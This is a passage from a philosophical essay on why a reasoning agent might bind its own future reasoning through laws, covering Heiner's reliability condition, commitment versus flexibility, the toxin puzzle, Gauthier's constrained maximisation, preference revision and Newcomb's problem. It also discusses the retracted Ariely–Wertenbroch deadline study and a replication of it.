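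The claim is strongest for the parts of a constitution that the agent cannot change. If it can repeal a law, unlimited resources make a considerable difference, because the agent that relies on K could check at every moment whether the law was still worth having. It could foresee that deleting the record of the fault would force it to believe Thursday's report, and amend the law before deleting the record. It would remain bound only if it had some reason to prefer the law as it was.

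An agent with unlimited resources would also lack the most common reason for adopting laws, which is to save effort. If perfect deliberation about the car took no effort, the driver would lose nothing by deliberating every morning, while the rule would still make him waste ten efforts. Such an agent might still restrict itself to guard against its own future errors.

Doyle makes the claim in a stronger and a weaker form. His 1989 abstract describes limits that exist independently of resources, while his conclusion describes habits shaping limits that "vary only slowly" as computing resources change. The weaker form fits laws that an agent adopts for itself. Once the driver has worked out his rule, he loses an expected 0.01 each morning to its mistakes. He would lose 0.5 by deliberating perfectly. That loss would have to shrink fiftyfold before he had reason to give up the rule, so a computer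 ten times as fast would not change his choice.

### Is adopting a rule just one more act?

A critic could accept all these differences and still deny that they require a separate theory. Adopting a rule is an act with an immediate downside and later effects, like buying a more reliable car. Expected utility already accounts for all of an act's consequences. The driver should adopt the rule on the first morning because 15 is less than 60, and the ordinary theory of rational choice is enough to show this.

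The critic is right about the standard, since Doyle applies the same notion of rationality to laws as to single steps, and nothing in the car example requires another. Doyle also cites a more general result from 1989 by the economist Barton Lipman, who showed that a hierarchy of decisions about how to decide is equivalent to one decision at the base level. However, Doyle notes that the equivalent decision may be enormous or even uncomputable. An agent might therefore know that the best rule is simply the best act and still have no practical way to find it.

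Practical methods for choosing steps can miss good rules completely. Suppose the driver evaluates each option only by its effect on the present morning, a shortcut similar to Russell and Wefald's single further step. Adopting the rule would cost 5 and save 0.05, for a net value of −4.95, so he declines. He gets the same answer every later morning. By the end, his total cost is at least 60, though each refusal was correct by his own test. To see that the rule is worthwhile, he must look more than 100 mornings ahead and predict how he will behave with and without it.

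Looking further ahead helps only if the agent has thought of the rule. There are usually far more candidate rules than candidate steps. In the gauge example, which has four attitudes, the agent can move from its present state to at most fifteen others. But there are 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 ways to fill in "A without B gives c" with those attitudes, though many of the resulting rules restrict nothing or duplicate one another. A theory of emendation has to explain how an agent could find a few rules worth comparing, and expected utility does not help with that.

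Conversely, a step can be seen as a rule that the agent applies once. Russell and Subramanian remark that finding the best deliberation for a decision coincides with bounded optimality if the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation. On this view, steps and rules differ mainly in how many cases each choice covers and how well the agent can foresee them. The difference is one of degree, but in the car example it accounts for the gap between a total cost of 60 and one of 15.

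### Choice of rules and choice within rules

Economists who study political constitutions draw a similar distinction. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan separate the choice of rules from choice within rules. Card players choose within rules when they decide which card to play, and they choose rules when they agree before the deal which hands win. A player who sees he has three kings knows which rules would favour him, but before the deal he can only consider what sort of game he would like to play all evening. Brennan and Buchanan argue that this uncertainty helps people agree, because none of them can tell which rule will favour him.

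An agent considering the law about K is in much the same position as the player before the deal. It does not know which reports will come, so it needs to consider how often K has unnoticed faults and how much the resulting errors will matter. As in the card game, choosing a rule and choosing a step of reasoning can serve the same interests but require different information.

The part of the argument about agreement carries over less easily, because an agent with one consistent set of preferences has nobody to agree with. Agreement becomes a problem again if the agent's preferences conflict, and Doyle treats some agents as groups of parts with different attitudes. He cites Buchanan's earlier work with Gordon Tullock among his sources on how groups reconcile conflicting preferences.

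A card player who dislikes his hand usually cannot change the rules, because the other players would object. But if the agent dislikes Thursday's report, it can immediately repeal the law about K, unless that law is entrenched or another law protects it. The agent would then be judging a change that affects every later report by its effect on this one.

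## Why an agent might restrict its own future reasoning

An agent that might repeal the law about K whenever a report is unwelcome could protect itself against this by making the law harder to repeal. But in the ordinary theory of choice, an agent never gains by giving up options, so anyone arguing for self-restriction has to show where real agents depart from that theory.

### The argument from added options

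Let A be a set of options and B a larger set that contains all of A. If the agent always takes the option with the highest utility U, then

max U over B ≥ max U over A.

An agent that gains an option can still choose whatever it would have chosen without it, so the extra option is at worst useless. It may be valuable if the agent expects to learn something before it chooses. In the case of laws of thought, the options are the states the laws allow, and a law that the agent cannot drop only removes some of them.

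The argument is valid, but it depends on four premises.

| Premise | What can happen if it is false | A restriction that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation is free | The agent spends effort on options it will reject | Following a default without considering alternatives |
| Preferences will not change | The agent later takes an option it now thinks worse | Removing that option in advance |
| Choice is reliable | The agent takes options that are worse by its own preferences | Barring the choices it tends to get wrong |
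| Nobody reacts to the agent's options | Others treat the agent worse because of what it might do | Giving up the option where others can see |

The driver adopted a rule about his car because deliberating took time and effort. Restrictions that work by changing what other people predict the agent will do raise a separate problem, because the agent may later have to do something that no longer benefits it. An agent can also have good reason to restrict its reasoning if its preferences change or it chooses unreliably, even when thinking takes no time or effort and no one else is involved.

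### Predicted changes of preference

The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. Suppose he values hearing the song and sailing on at 10, sailing past without hearing it at 0, and going to the Sirens at −100. He knows that while he hears the song he will want above all to go to them. He will therefore end up with −100 if he listens untied, 0 if he blocks his ears, and 10 if he listens tied to the mast.

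The argument from added options fails here because Ulysses evaluates his options in advance by one function, U, but will choose among them by another, V. The value he now assigns to a set of options is therefore the U of the option with the highest V, and adding options can lower that value.

In Doyle's theory, this danger extends to beliefs because the agent also selects them by expected utility. Suppose K reports a flood on the morning of a picnic. If the agent wants the picnic much more than it did the day before, it may find it worthwhile to reject the report. The agent could prevent this by adopting, in advance, a law that makes it believe the report and that it cannot drop that morning.

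Predicting a change of preference is not enough to justify preventing its effects. Ulysses has good reason to act on his earlier preferences, since the later ones will last only as long as the Sirens' song and acting on them would kill him. But an agent that expects to learn more about what it values would also block improvements if it protected its present preferences against every change.

Elster had compared political constitutions to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast, but he largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). People who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as political opponents or later generations. The constitutions may also fail to bind anyone, because a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its decision.

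Both doubts apply to artificial agents. A designer who entrenches a law binds an agent that had no part in the decision. In an agent made up of parts with different attitudes, the part currently in control may adopt a law to bind its rivals. Calling either case self-restriction obscures whose purposes the law serves. An agent that controls its whole constitution is like Elster's society, because it can undo whatever it uses to bind itself.

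### Unreliable judgement

An agent whose preferences never change may still do better without an option it often uses at the wrong time. The economist Ronald Heiner studied this case, and *Reliability of Decision Making* (Araki, 1990) contrasts his approach with standard decision theory, which assumes that an agent extracts all the information from any message it observes and then takes the best action. Heiner allows both the message and the agent's ability to use it to be imperfect. He calls the difference between the agent's competence and the difficulty of its problem the C-D gap.

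Heiner (1983), in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, uses this gap to explain why behaviour is so regular. A perfect chooser would adjust to every change in its circumstances and might be very hard to predict. An agent that adjusts badly does better by ignoring many of these changes and following a rule.

His reliability condition determines when an agent should be free to depart from a rule. For the agent that relies on K, a departure means overriding a report, and the symbols have the following meanings:

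- *p* is the probability that a report is wrong, so that overriding it would be correct.
- *r* is the probability that the agent overrides a report if the report is wrong.
- *w* is the probability that the agent overrides a report if the report is right.
- *g* is the gain from overriding a wrong report.
- *l* is the loss from overriding a right one.

Per report, the agent can expect to gain *prg* from its correct overrides and to lose (1 − *p*)*wl* from its mistaken ones. Overrides are worth permitting if the gain is larger, which is the case when

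*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose that 5 per cent of K's reports are wrong, that a correct override gains 10, and that a mistaken one loses 2. The agent overrides 60 per cent of the wrong reports and 20 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. For overriding to be worthwhile, this ratio would have to exceed (2/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 3.8, so the agent should bar itself from overriding K.

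The agent loses overall by overriding reports, even though its judgement is better than chance, because right reports are nineteen times as common as wrong ones. It is three times as likely to override a wrong report as a right one, and a correct override gains five times what a mistaken one loses. But in 1,000 reports, it correctly overrides 30 and gains 300, while it mistakenly overrides 190 and loses 380, a net loss of 80.

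One objection to using this result as an argument for restriction is that an agent would not need a law if it knew these figures and applied them whenever it was inclined to override. Only 30 of the 220 reports it is inclined to override are wrong, or about 14 per cent. Overriding has a positive expected value only if the chance that the report is wrong exceeds one in six, or about 17 per cent. So the agent would accept the report anyway, and by the argument from added options it would lose nothing by keeping the freedom to override.

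The objection is correct about an agent that allows for its own unreliability when it chooses, but many agents don't allow for it. If such an agent thinks a doubtful report is as likely to be wrong as right, it will expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 by overriding the report, and will do so. A law helps this agent because it is based on the record of 1,000 reports, which the agent would neglect when considering just one.

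Doyle gives a related reason for letting stored rules determine conclusions. Acting on what one has learned from experience is much easier than recalling which experiences taught it. An agent that reopens a settled question may therefore have forgotten some of the evidence behind its first decision, which makes its later judgement unreliable.

An agent can also apply Heiner's condition separately to each kind of departure. Suppose half of the correct overrides follow the discovery of a crack in the gauge, and the agent overrides only 1 per cent of the right reports because of such discoveries. For these overrides *r*/*w* is 0.3/0.01 = 30, far above 3.8. For the others it is 0.3/0.19, or about 1.6. The agent should allow overrides after it finds a crack and bar the rest. Over 1,000 reports it would gain 131 this way, but nothing under a complete ban. The original law about K already has this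 form, since it makes an exception for recorded faults, but it works only if the agent cannot record a fault merely because it dislikes the report.

### The cost of rigidity

An agent that removes options to guard against temptation also loses the ability to respond to new information. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analyse this trade-off in a model of saving. A person divides a total *y* between present consumption *c* and future consumption *k*. Before choosing, she learns how much she needs to consume now, which the model represents by a number θ with an average of 1. In advance she wants to maximise the expected value of

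θU(*c*) + W(*k*),

where U and W are the utilities of present and future consumption. When the time comes, however, she maximises

θU(*c*) + βW(*k*).

The factor β is at most 1, and 1 − β measures her temptation to consume now. Both versions of her agree that she should consume more when her need is greater, but the later one wants to consume too much at every level of need. She must decide in advance which divisions of *y* to leave available.

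An agent who faces no temptation should keep every option, as the argument from added options implies. If she faces temptation but will learn nothing new, she should choose a plan now and remove all the other options. The choice is difficult when she faces temptation, expects new information, and is the only one who can observe her need. If others could verify her need, she could make a binding agreement that specified the right division for each level of need.

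An example with invented figures shows how the answer depends on β. Let *y* be 100, let U and W both be logarithms, and let θ be 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability.

| Present consumption | Low need (θ = 0.8) | High need (θ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, judged in advance | 44 | 55 |
| Free choice under weak temptation (β = 0.9) | 47 | 57 |
| Free choice under strong temptation (β = 0.5) | 62 | 71 |

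Under weak temptation, she can achieve the best plan by limiting herself to two options, consuming 44 or 55. When her need is low, she would like 47, but it is unavailable and 55 is too much even for her later preferences, so she chooses 44. Under strong temptation this fails, because she would choose 55 whatever her need. The best restriction is then to fix consumption at 50. She can no longer respond to her need, but judged in advance this is still better than free choice.

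When needs vary continuously, Amador and colleagues find that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, this minimum is the only restriction, and she may save any amount above it. At the highest levels of consumption, her later self would spend more than her earlier self would want at any level of need, so letting her choose those levels has no value. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the earlier paper's results. They showed that the best restriction can involve "money burning", in which she has to waste some resources, even when there are only two levels of need. The waste can discourage her from claiming a high need when she does not have one.

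The same reasoning suggests that the agent with the picnic should restrict itself in one direction only. If it is tempted to disbelieve flood warnings but not reports of low water, it can forbid itself to override the warnings while staying free to doubt the reports. A law against all overrides would prevent useful judgements as well as harmful ones.

An agent's laws of thought cannot include an exception for every circumstance in which a departure would be right. Halac and Yared observe that fiscal constitutions, which limit how governments tax and spend, likewise cannot prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so leaving some discretion may be best.

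Removing options can also help an agent that would never have taken them. Amador and colleagues extend their analysis to a theory by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which resisting temptation takes effort. A person who always resists may then gain from a restriction because she no longer has to make that effort.

### What experiments on deadlines show

People who set themselves a deadline earlier than necessary give up options and often risk a penalty. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that they gain by this was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). The paper claimed that people set themselves such deadlines and that these improved their work, though less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. The journal retracted it on 2 September 2026 after analysts found signs of tampering in the data (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination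 study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026), so it can no longer support either claim.

The paper described two main experiments. In one, 99 professionals on a course wrote three short papers. Those given fixed, evenly spaced deadlines supposedly averaged a grade of 88.76, compared with 85.67 for those who set their own. In the other, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts, each with 100 planted errors. They were to earn 10 cents for every error they found and lose $1 for every day they were late. One group had weekly deadlines, another set its own, and a third had only a final deadline. According to the paper, the group with weekly deadlines found the most errors and the one with only a final deadline found the fewest.

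In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined the proofreading data. Participants with weekly deadlines averaged 136.1 corrections and those with only a final date averaged 71.1, an implausibly large difference for such an experiment. Of the 20 participants with only a final date, 18 had the same number of corrections as another participant on each of the three texts. Simonsohn and his colleagues concluded that the data were fabricated or severely tampered with. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found their evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies and said that he could not answer the questions about them from his surviving records.

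The best evidence on the proofreading task now comes from Hyndman and Bisin's *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2025), which randomly assigned 124 people to the same three kinds of deadline and doubled the payments and penalties. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the final date. But the type of deadline had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. Many participants never submitted some or all of the texts. The submission rate was highest with weekly deadlines, at only 52 per cent.

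Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the effects in the original data, which were far too large to be credible, so they could have missed a small benefit. Other experiments they describe suggest that deadlines can do harm. Burger, Charness and Lynham offered people $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded with only a final deadline, compared with about 40 per cent of those who also had weekly targets. In their own earlier experiment, Bisin and Hyndman found that strict deadlines, after which participants could not submit, reduced performance. They thought people put the work off until shortly before the deadline and then found it harder than expected.

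Wertenbroch separates the demand for restrictions from their effectiveness. He considers the demand fairly robust, citing several other studies, including one on a savings product in the Philippines. The replication supports him on demand, since most people chose to bind themselves, but it doesn't support the claim that they benefited. A person may correctly predict that she will procrastinate and still choose a deadline that doesn't help, or one that takes away her chance to finish later. An agent that adopts laws to correct its own failings can make the same mistake, which in Heiner's condition would appear as a wrong estimate of *r*, *w* or *p*.

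### When a revisable restriction still restricts

Elster's doubt about societies also applies to any agent that can repeal its own laws. If the agent can repeal a law immediately and effortlessly, and decides whether to do so in the same way as it decides whether to accept a report, the law offers no protection, because the agent will repeal it, reject the report and then readopt it. To restrict the agent, a revisable law must be harder or slower to repeal, or its repeal must depend on different grounds from those the agent uses to judge reports.

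Delaying repeal protects against temporary changes of preference. Suppose another law postpones every repeal by a day. On the morning of the picnic the agent can give notice that it is repealing the law about K, but it must still believe that morning's flood warning. By the next day it may no longer want to reject the warning. Ulysses, similarly, needed to be restrained only while he could hear the song. The law that imposes the delay must also apply to its own repeal, or the agent would remove it first.

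A penalty for repealing the law stops the agent from acting on weak inclinations to override a report, but not on strong ones. Suppose the penalty is 5. If the agent thinks a report is as likely to be wrong as right, it expects to gain only 4 from overriding it, so it leaves the law alone. If it is 90 per cent sure that the report is wrong, it expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, so it repeals the law. The penalty is useful only if the agent's strong doubts are right more often than its weak ones. An agent that is most confident when it is most mistaken would repeal the law when it should keep it.

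Neither device is much use to an agent that will judge single reports as poorly tomorrow as it does today. It needs to base repeal on evidence other than its doubts about the latest report. With the figures above, Heiner's condition favours overrides when more than one report in sixteen is wrong. The agent could therefore count the reports that later proved wrong, and repeal the law only if there were more than 50 in the last 800. One suspicious report would then hardly affect its decision, but a gradual decline in the gauge's accuracy would eventually lead to repeal.

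The alternative is to make the ban permanent, which stops the agent from repealing it for bad reasons but also for good ones. Suppose the gauge ages until 10 per cent of its reports are wrong, while the other figures stay the same. Over 1,000 reports, an agent without the ban would now gain 600 from correct overrides and lose 360 from mistaken ones, so the ban leaves it 240 worse off. When the gauge was newer, the ban left it 80 better off. If more than a quarter of all the reports it will ever receive come from the aged gauge, the agent would be better off with no ban than with a permanent one.

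## Rules that are rational to adopt but seem irrational to follow

An agent that bans itself from overriding gauge K expects that obeying the ban will prevent mistakes. Other rules are worth adopting even though the agent can see from the start that obeying them will only harm it, because the benefit comes from having the rule.

Whether it is rational to adopt a rule is therefore a separate question from whether each act under it is rational. For the rules considered so far, the answers mostly agree. The driver cannot easily tell on which mornings his rule fails, and the agent that obeys the ban on overriding K has good reason to distrust its judgement in the moment. The answers differ when an agent knows the relevant facts, reasons about them correctly and without effort, still has its original preferences, and sees that it would do better to break the rule.

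### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't need to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind.

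Suppose that the million is worth 100 to her and that the illness costs her 1.

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | 99 | 100 |
| Does not intend to drink | −1 | 0 |

Whatever the scanner found, she is better off by 1 if she does not drink the toxin. But she cannot form the intention to drink tonight while planning to change her mind tomorrow, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink and, as Kavka remarks, at most intends to intend.

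She could secure 99 with outside help. She might arrange that, if she fails to drink, all her money goes to her least favourite political party or a hitman kills her. The billionaire's terms rule out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Without them, Kavka thinks, she will find it extremely difficult or impossible to form the intention. He holds that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, and she has strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Reasons for action limit what a person can intend, just as evidence limits what she can believe. Mele notes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that most commentators have asked about rational intentions, but the puzzle also raises hard questions about what intending is.

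An agent that can revise its own constitution has an ordinary ability that closely resembles one of the forbidden tricks. It could adopt one law requiring its state to contain the intention to drink, and another blocking the repeal of either law until tomorrow evening. The scanner would find the intention at midnight, and the agent would drink in the afternoon and end up with 99. Kavka might deny that this is a real intention, because a law sustains it rather than a reason to drink. Doyle's test is easier to pass, because he classes an attitude as an intention by its role in producing action. But the agent would fail even that test if it could repeal the law in the morning and already planned to, since the attitude would then never lead it to drink.

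If the agent can protect the law, adopting it is clearly worthwhile. The remaining question is whether the agent acts rationally when it drinks the toxin in the afternoon, with the million already in the bank.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier would say that it is rational to follow a rule that it was rational to adopt. His disputed premise is that an act is rational if it follows from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. A disposition is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way, and an agent could give itself one by adopting a law of thought about its intentions.

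In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier uses the premise to argue that self-interested agents have reason to behave morally. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting. An agent gets 1 if it alone defects, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if both defect, and 0 if it alone cooperates, with 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two agents that reason this way each get u′, although both would prefer u″.

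Gauthier calls an agent that always takes the most profitable action a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it takes to be constrained maximisers too, and defects against everyone else. Agents can detect each other's dispositions, but not perfectly, so whether constraint pays depends on how often they get it right. Three probabilities matter:

- *r* is the probability that an agent's partner is a constrained maximiser.
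- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that, when the two types meet, the constrained maximiser fails to recognise the other, which does recognise it and exploits it.

In all other cases both agents defect and get u′. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ over this when it achieves cooperation and loses u′ when its partner exploits it, so it can expect

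u′ + *rp*(u″ − u′) − (1 − *r*)*q*u′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ when it exploits someone, so it can expect

u′ + *rq*(1 − u′).

The first amount is larger if *rp*(u″ − u′) > *rq*(1 − u′) + (1 − *r*)*q*u′. Dividing by *rq*(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − *r*)u′/[*r*(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the losses to exploiters, which matter more when constrained maximisers are rare.

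If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and *r* is 1/2, the two terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q* for constrained maximisation to have the higher expected utility. When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.43 and a straightforward maximiser 0.40. When *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the constrained maximiser can expect only about 0.38, and the straightforward maximiser about 0.43.

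The condition also depends on how many others have adopted the disposition. If only one agent in ten is a constrained maximiser, the threshold rises from 3 to 11. When *p* is four times *q*, constraint is advantageous only if more than a third of the population practises it, so an agent surrounded by straightforward maximisers has no reason to be the first to adopt it.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. Two rational agents who confront each other would both choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions. The difficulty is that the formula treats *r* as given, but if the partner is also choosing its disposition, *r* depends on what the partner expects the agent to choose.

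Even where the condition holds, it shows only that the disposition is worth having. Gauthier still needs his premise to conclude that cooperating is rational.

### Once the other agent has acted

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that the premise has contradictory implications. Before the partner chooses, a disposition to cooperate is useful because it may lead the partner to cooperate. Once the partner has chosen, that disposition can only make the agent pass up the higher payoff, so the most profitable disposition to adopt is one to defect. By Gauthier's premise, an act that follows from this new disposition would also be rational, so the premise supports both cooperating and defecting. MacIntosh thinks the disposition to defect should prevail because it fits the new circumstances. A partner who foresees the switch will not cooperate.

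If the agent made its disposition irrevocable, it would cooperate, and so would a partner with the same disposition. MacIntosh objects that the disposition would cause the cooperation but would not make it rational. He also considers judging a disposition by its overall results. But once the partner has acted, what is best overall from then on changes, so the conflict returns.

Gauthier could reply that only results measured from the start should count. This would remove the contradiction, and MacIntosh's argument does not show that the reply is incoherent. But an opponent would deny that only those results count, and Gauthier cannot defend this view by pointing out that the disposition is beneficial, because the later disposition is beneficial too.

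Some cooperation does not need Gauthier's premise. The standard definition of a best response assumes that a player's beliefs about the others stay the same if he switches strategy. *Translucent Players* (2014) drops this assumption, so a player may believe that the others will behave differently if he deviates. With the payoffs above, suppose the partner will cooperate unless it detects that the agent is about to defect, which it does with probability *d*. Cooperating is worth 2/3, and defecting is worth (1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × 1/3. If *d* is above 1/2, defecting is worth less, so a straightforward maximiser would cooperate. Gauthier needs his premise when *d* is too low for that, most obviously when it is zero because the partner has already cooperated.

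### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit rejects the premise. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him thoroughly irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. On this view, the agent that can adopt the law about the toxin should do so, although it will act irrationally when it later drinks.

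Parfit's position avoids an awkward consequence of Gauthier's. Suppose someone pays an agent to adopt a law that makes it erase its useful records every Sunday, and the payment depends only on the adoption. The law may well be worth adopting, but it is hard to believe that this makes erasing the records rational once the agent has the money, particularly if the agent can now repeal the law.

Gauthier's best objection concerns agents with no drug or protected law. If such an agent is rational by Parfit's standard, it will not drink the toxin. It can foresee this, so it will not intend to drink either, and it gets 0. An agent that could act on Gauthier's premise would get 99, and both agents would agree that 99 is better. Gauthier thinks that a conception of rationality meant to serve an agent's aims should not leave it worse off than a rival conception would.

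Parfit can answer that the billionaire rewards a disposition to do something irrational, and that such a reward is no evidence that the act itself is rational. This seems correct, but his agent still depends on devices that override its later judgement, and these can be as crude as a permanent ban. The drug's effect on the man's judgement makes threats useless against him, but it also means he cannot be trusted to look after his children.

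### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, defends an agent that needs no device like Ulysses's ropes. A resolute agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because it is the plan, even if it would choose otherwise without one. McClennen contrasts it with a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices and rejects any plan it would abandon. Offered the million, the sophisticated agent expects not to drink and gets 0, while the resolute agent intends to drink, does so, and gets 99.

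McClennen defends resoluteness on the grounds that it makes the agent better off by its own preferences. The resolute agent is far richer than the sophisticated one, even in the afternoon when it feels ill. But when it decides whether to drink, the million is already in the bank and will stay there either way. It can drink and have 99 or not drink and have 100.

The resolute agent's plan to drink must therefore give it a reason to drink. If the agent has come to prefer keeping its plans, then drinking best satisfies its present preferences, and resoluteness adds nothing to the ordinary theory. If it has no such preference, it acts against its preferences, and MacIntosh denies that a resolution can make that rational. McClennen's view therefore requires that a plan provide a reason that does not depend on any preference. A law of thought could stop an agent from reopening a plan unless something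 unforeseen happened, but that would only explain how the agent keeps to the plan, without giving it a reason to do so.

### Revising preferences

*Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) accepts that rational acts must maximise the satisfaction of the agent's preferences, and proposes that the agent change its preferences so that its later act meets this requirement. The main example is a nuclear power that wants to minimise harm to everyone. An enemy will attack unless this power intends to retaliate, but retaliating would only add to the harm. MacIntosh argues that the power should come to prefer retaliating if attacked. Adopting this preference maximises the satisfaction of its original preferences, and retaliating after an attack would maximise the satisfaction of its new ones.

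The agent adopts the new preference to prevent harm, but it then prefers retaliation for its own sake, so the preference persists even if deterrence fails. In this respect the proposal improves on Gauthier's. A constrained maximiser that has kept its old preferences has reason to drop its disposition once its partner has acted, but an agent with revised preferences has no reason to change back, because doing so would be a loss by its present preferences.

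MacIntosh wants the revision to be as small as possible. The person who takes the billionaire's offer should go on disliking nausea, except for nausea that she had to intend to get the million. The nuclear power should prefer to retaliate only against attackers whom its readiness could have deterred. Otherwise it would have to retaliate even after learning that nothing it did could have prevented the attack.

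In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that revise their preferences to rank mutual cooperation first may still have no reason to cooperate. Suppose each agent values mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 10 = 25, and defecting is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25. MacIntosh therefore makes the new preferences depend on the partner's character, so that the agent prefers to cooperate with those who have preferences like its own and to defect against those who always defect or always cooperate.

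Kavka called such changes corruption, because the agent arranges to become someone whose acts are wrong by its present preferences. MacIntosh replies that this charge requires a standard that the later conduct fails to meet. The only standard available is the agent's original preferences, which gave it reason to make the change.

A harder objection to answer is that if a preference for drinking would be profitable, that seems to justify wanting to have the preference without giving any reason to want to drink. An agent normally prefers something because of what it is like or what it leads to, and here the profit comes from having the preference. MacIntosh maintains that in these special situations an argument for the preference is also an argument for the thing preferred. He adds that if an agent's preferences do not respond directly to such arguments, it can use conditioning to change them,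 taking the drawbacks into account.

An artificial agent that can edit its preferences would not need conditioning, which makes the objection more pressing. Such an agent could ensure that almost any future act best satisfies its preferences by first installing a preference for that act. The act would then be rational by the agent's current preferences, but this is little reason to favour it. Drinking the toxin still loses the agent 1 by its original preferences, so it ends up with 99, as it would with a protected law or a resolute character. MacIntosh has shown how an agent could drink without acting against its preferences at the time. It is still an open question whether those are the right preferences to judge the act by, and the same question arises for any change of rules that also changes the agent's values.

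### Replacing a decision rule before a prediction

An agent can face the same difficulty over its whole method of choosing. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both.

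Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. The agent's choice cannot alter what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether the million is there or not. The theory therefore favours taking both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who do so average

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000,

while those who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

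Now suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory learns of the game before the predictor examines the agent. If the agent replaces its decision rule with one that takes only the opaque box, the predictor will probably detect the new rule and put the million in. The change causes an expected gain of $979,000, so causal decision theory favours making it if it costs less than that. Like the agent with the toxin, this agent adopts a rule that will later require an act it now considers a mistake.

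The same reasoning gives a different answer for predictions that have already been made. Suppose the agent can first change its rule on Monday. One predictor examined it on Sunday and filled a pair of boxes, and another will examine it on Tuesday and fill a second pair. The agent will choose from both pairs on Wednesday. Nothing it does on Monday can affect the contents of Sunday's boxes, so a rule that left Sunday's transparent box behind would only lose it $1,000. According to causal decision theory, the best rule to adopt on Monday is therefore one that takes both of Sunday's boxes but only the opaque one of Tuesday's.

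The replacement rule treats the two predictions differently because adopting it can causally influence only Tuesday's. If Tuesday's predictor worked entirely from a copy of the agent made on Sunday, the replacement would treat both predictions the same way. If both predictors are 99 per cent reliable about the agent's choices on Wednesday, even after a change of rule, the agent can expect $11,000 from Sunday's boxes and $990,000 from Tuesday's, or $1,001,000 in all. An agent that always took only the opaque box could expect $1,980,000.

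Critics find it arbitrary that an agent should behave differently in two otherwise identical games because of the day on which it first became able to change its rule. A defender can compare the change to a vaccination, which is worth having before an infection and may be useless after it. This comparison explains why the date matters on Monday, but it does not help much on Wednesday, when the agent can no longer influence either pair of boxes and would take everything if it still used causal decision theory.

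### Whether self-replacement refutes a theory

Causal decision theory can consistently recommend replacing itself on Monday and taking both boxes on Wednesday, because the two acts have different effects. Replacing the rule on Monday makes it likely that Tuesday's predictor will put in a million dollars, while leaving the transparent box on Wednesday only loses the agent $1,000. So although a theory of rational choice is supposed to guide an agent's decisions, the theory's recommendation to stop using it does not show that it is false. Parfit makes a similar point about theories of self-interest, which may imply that a person would do better with motives other than self-interest. Such a theory does not fail in its own terms, since it correctly identifies the motives that would serve her best.

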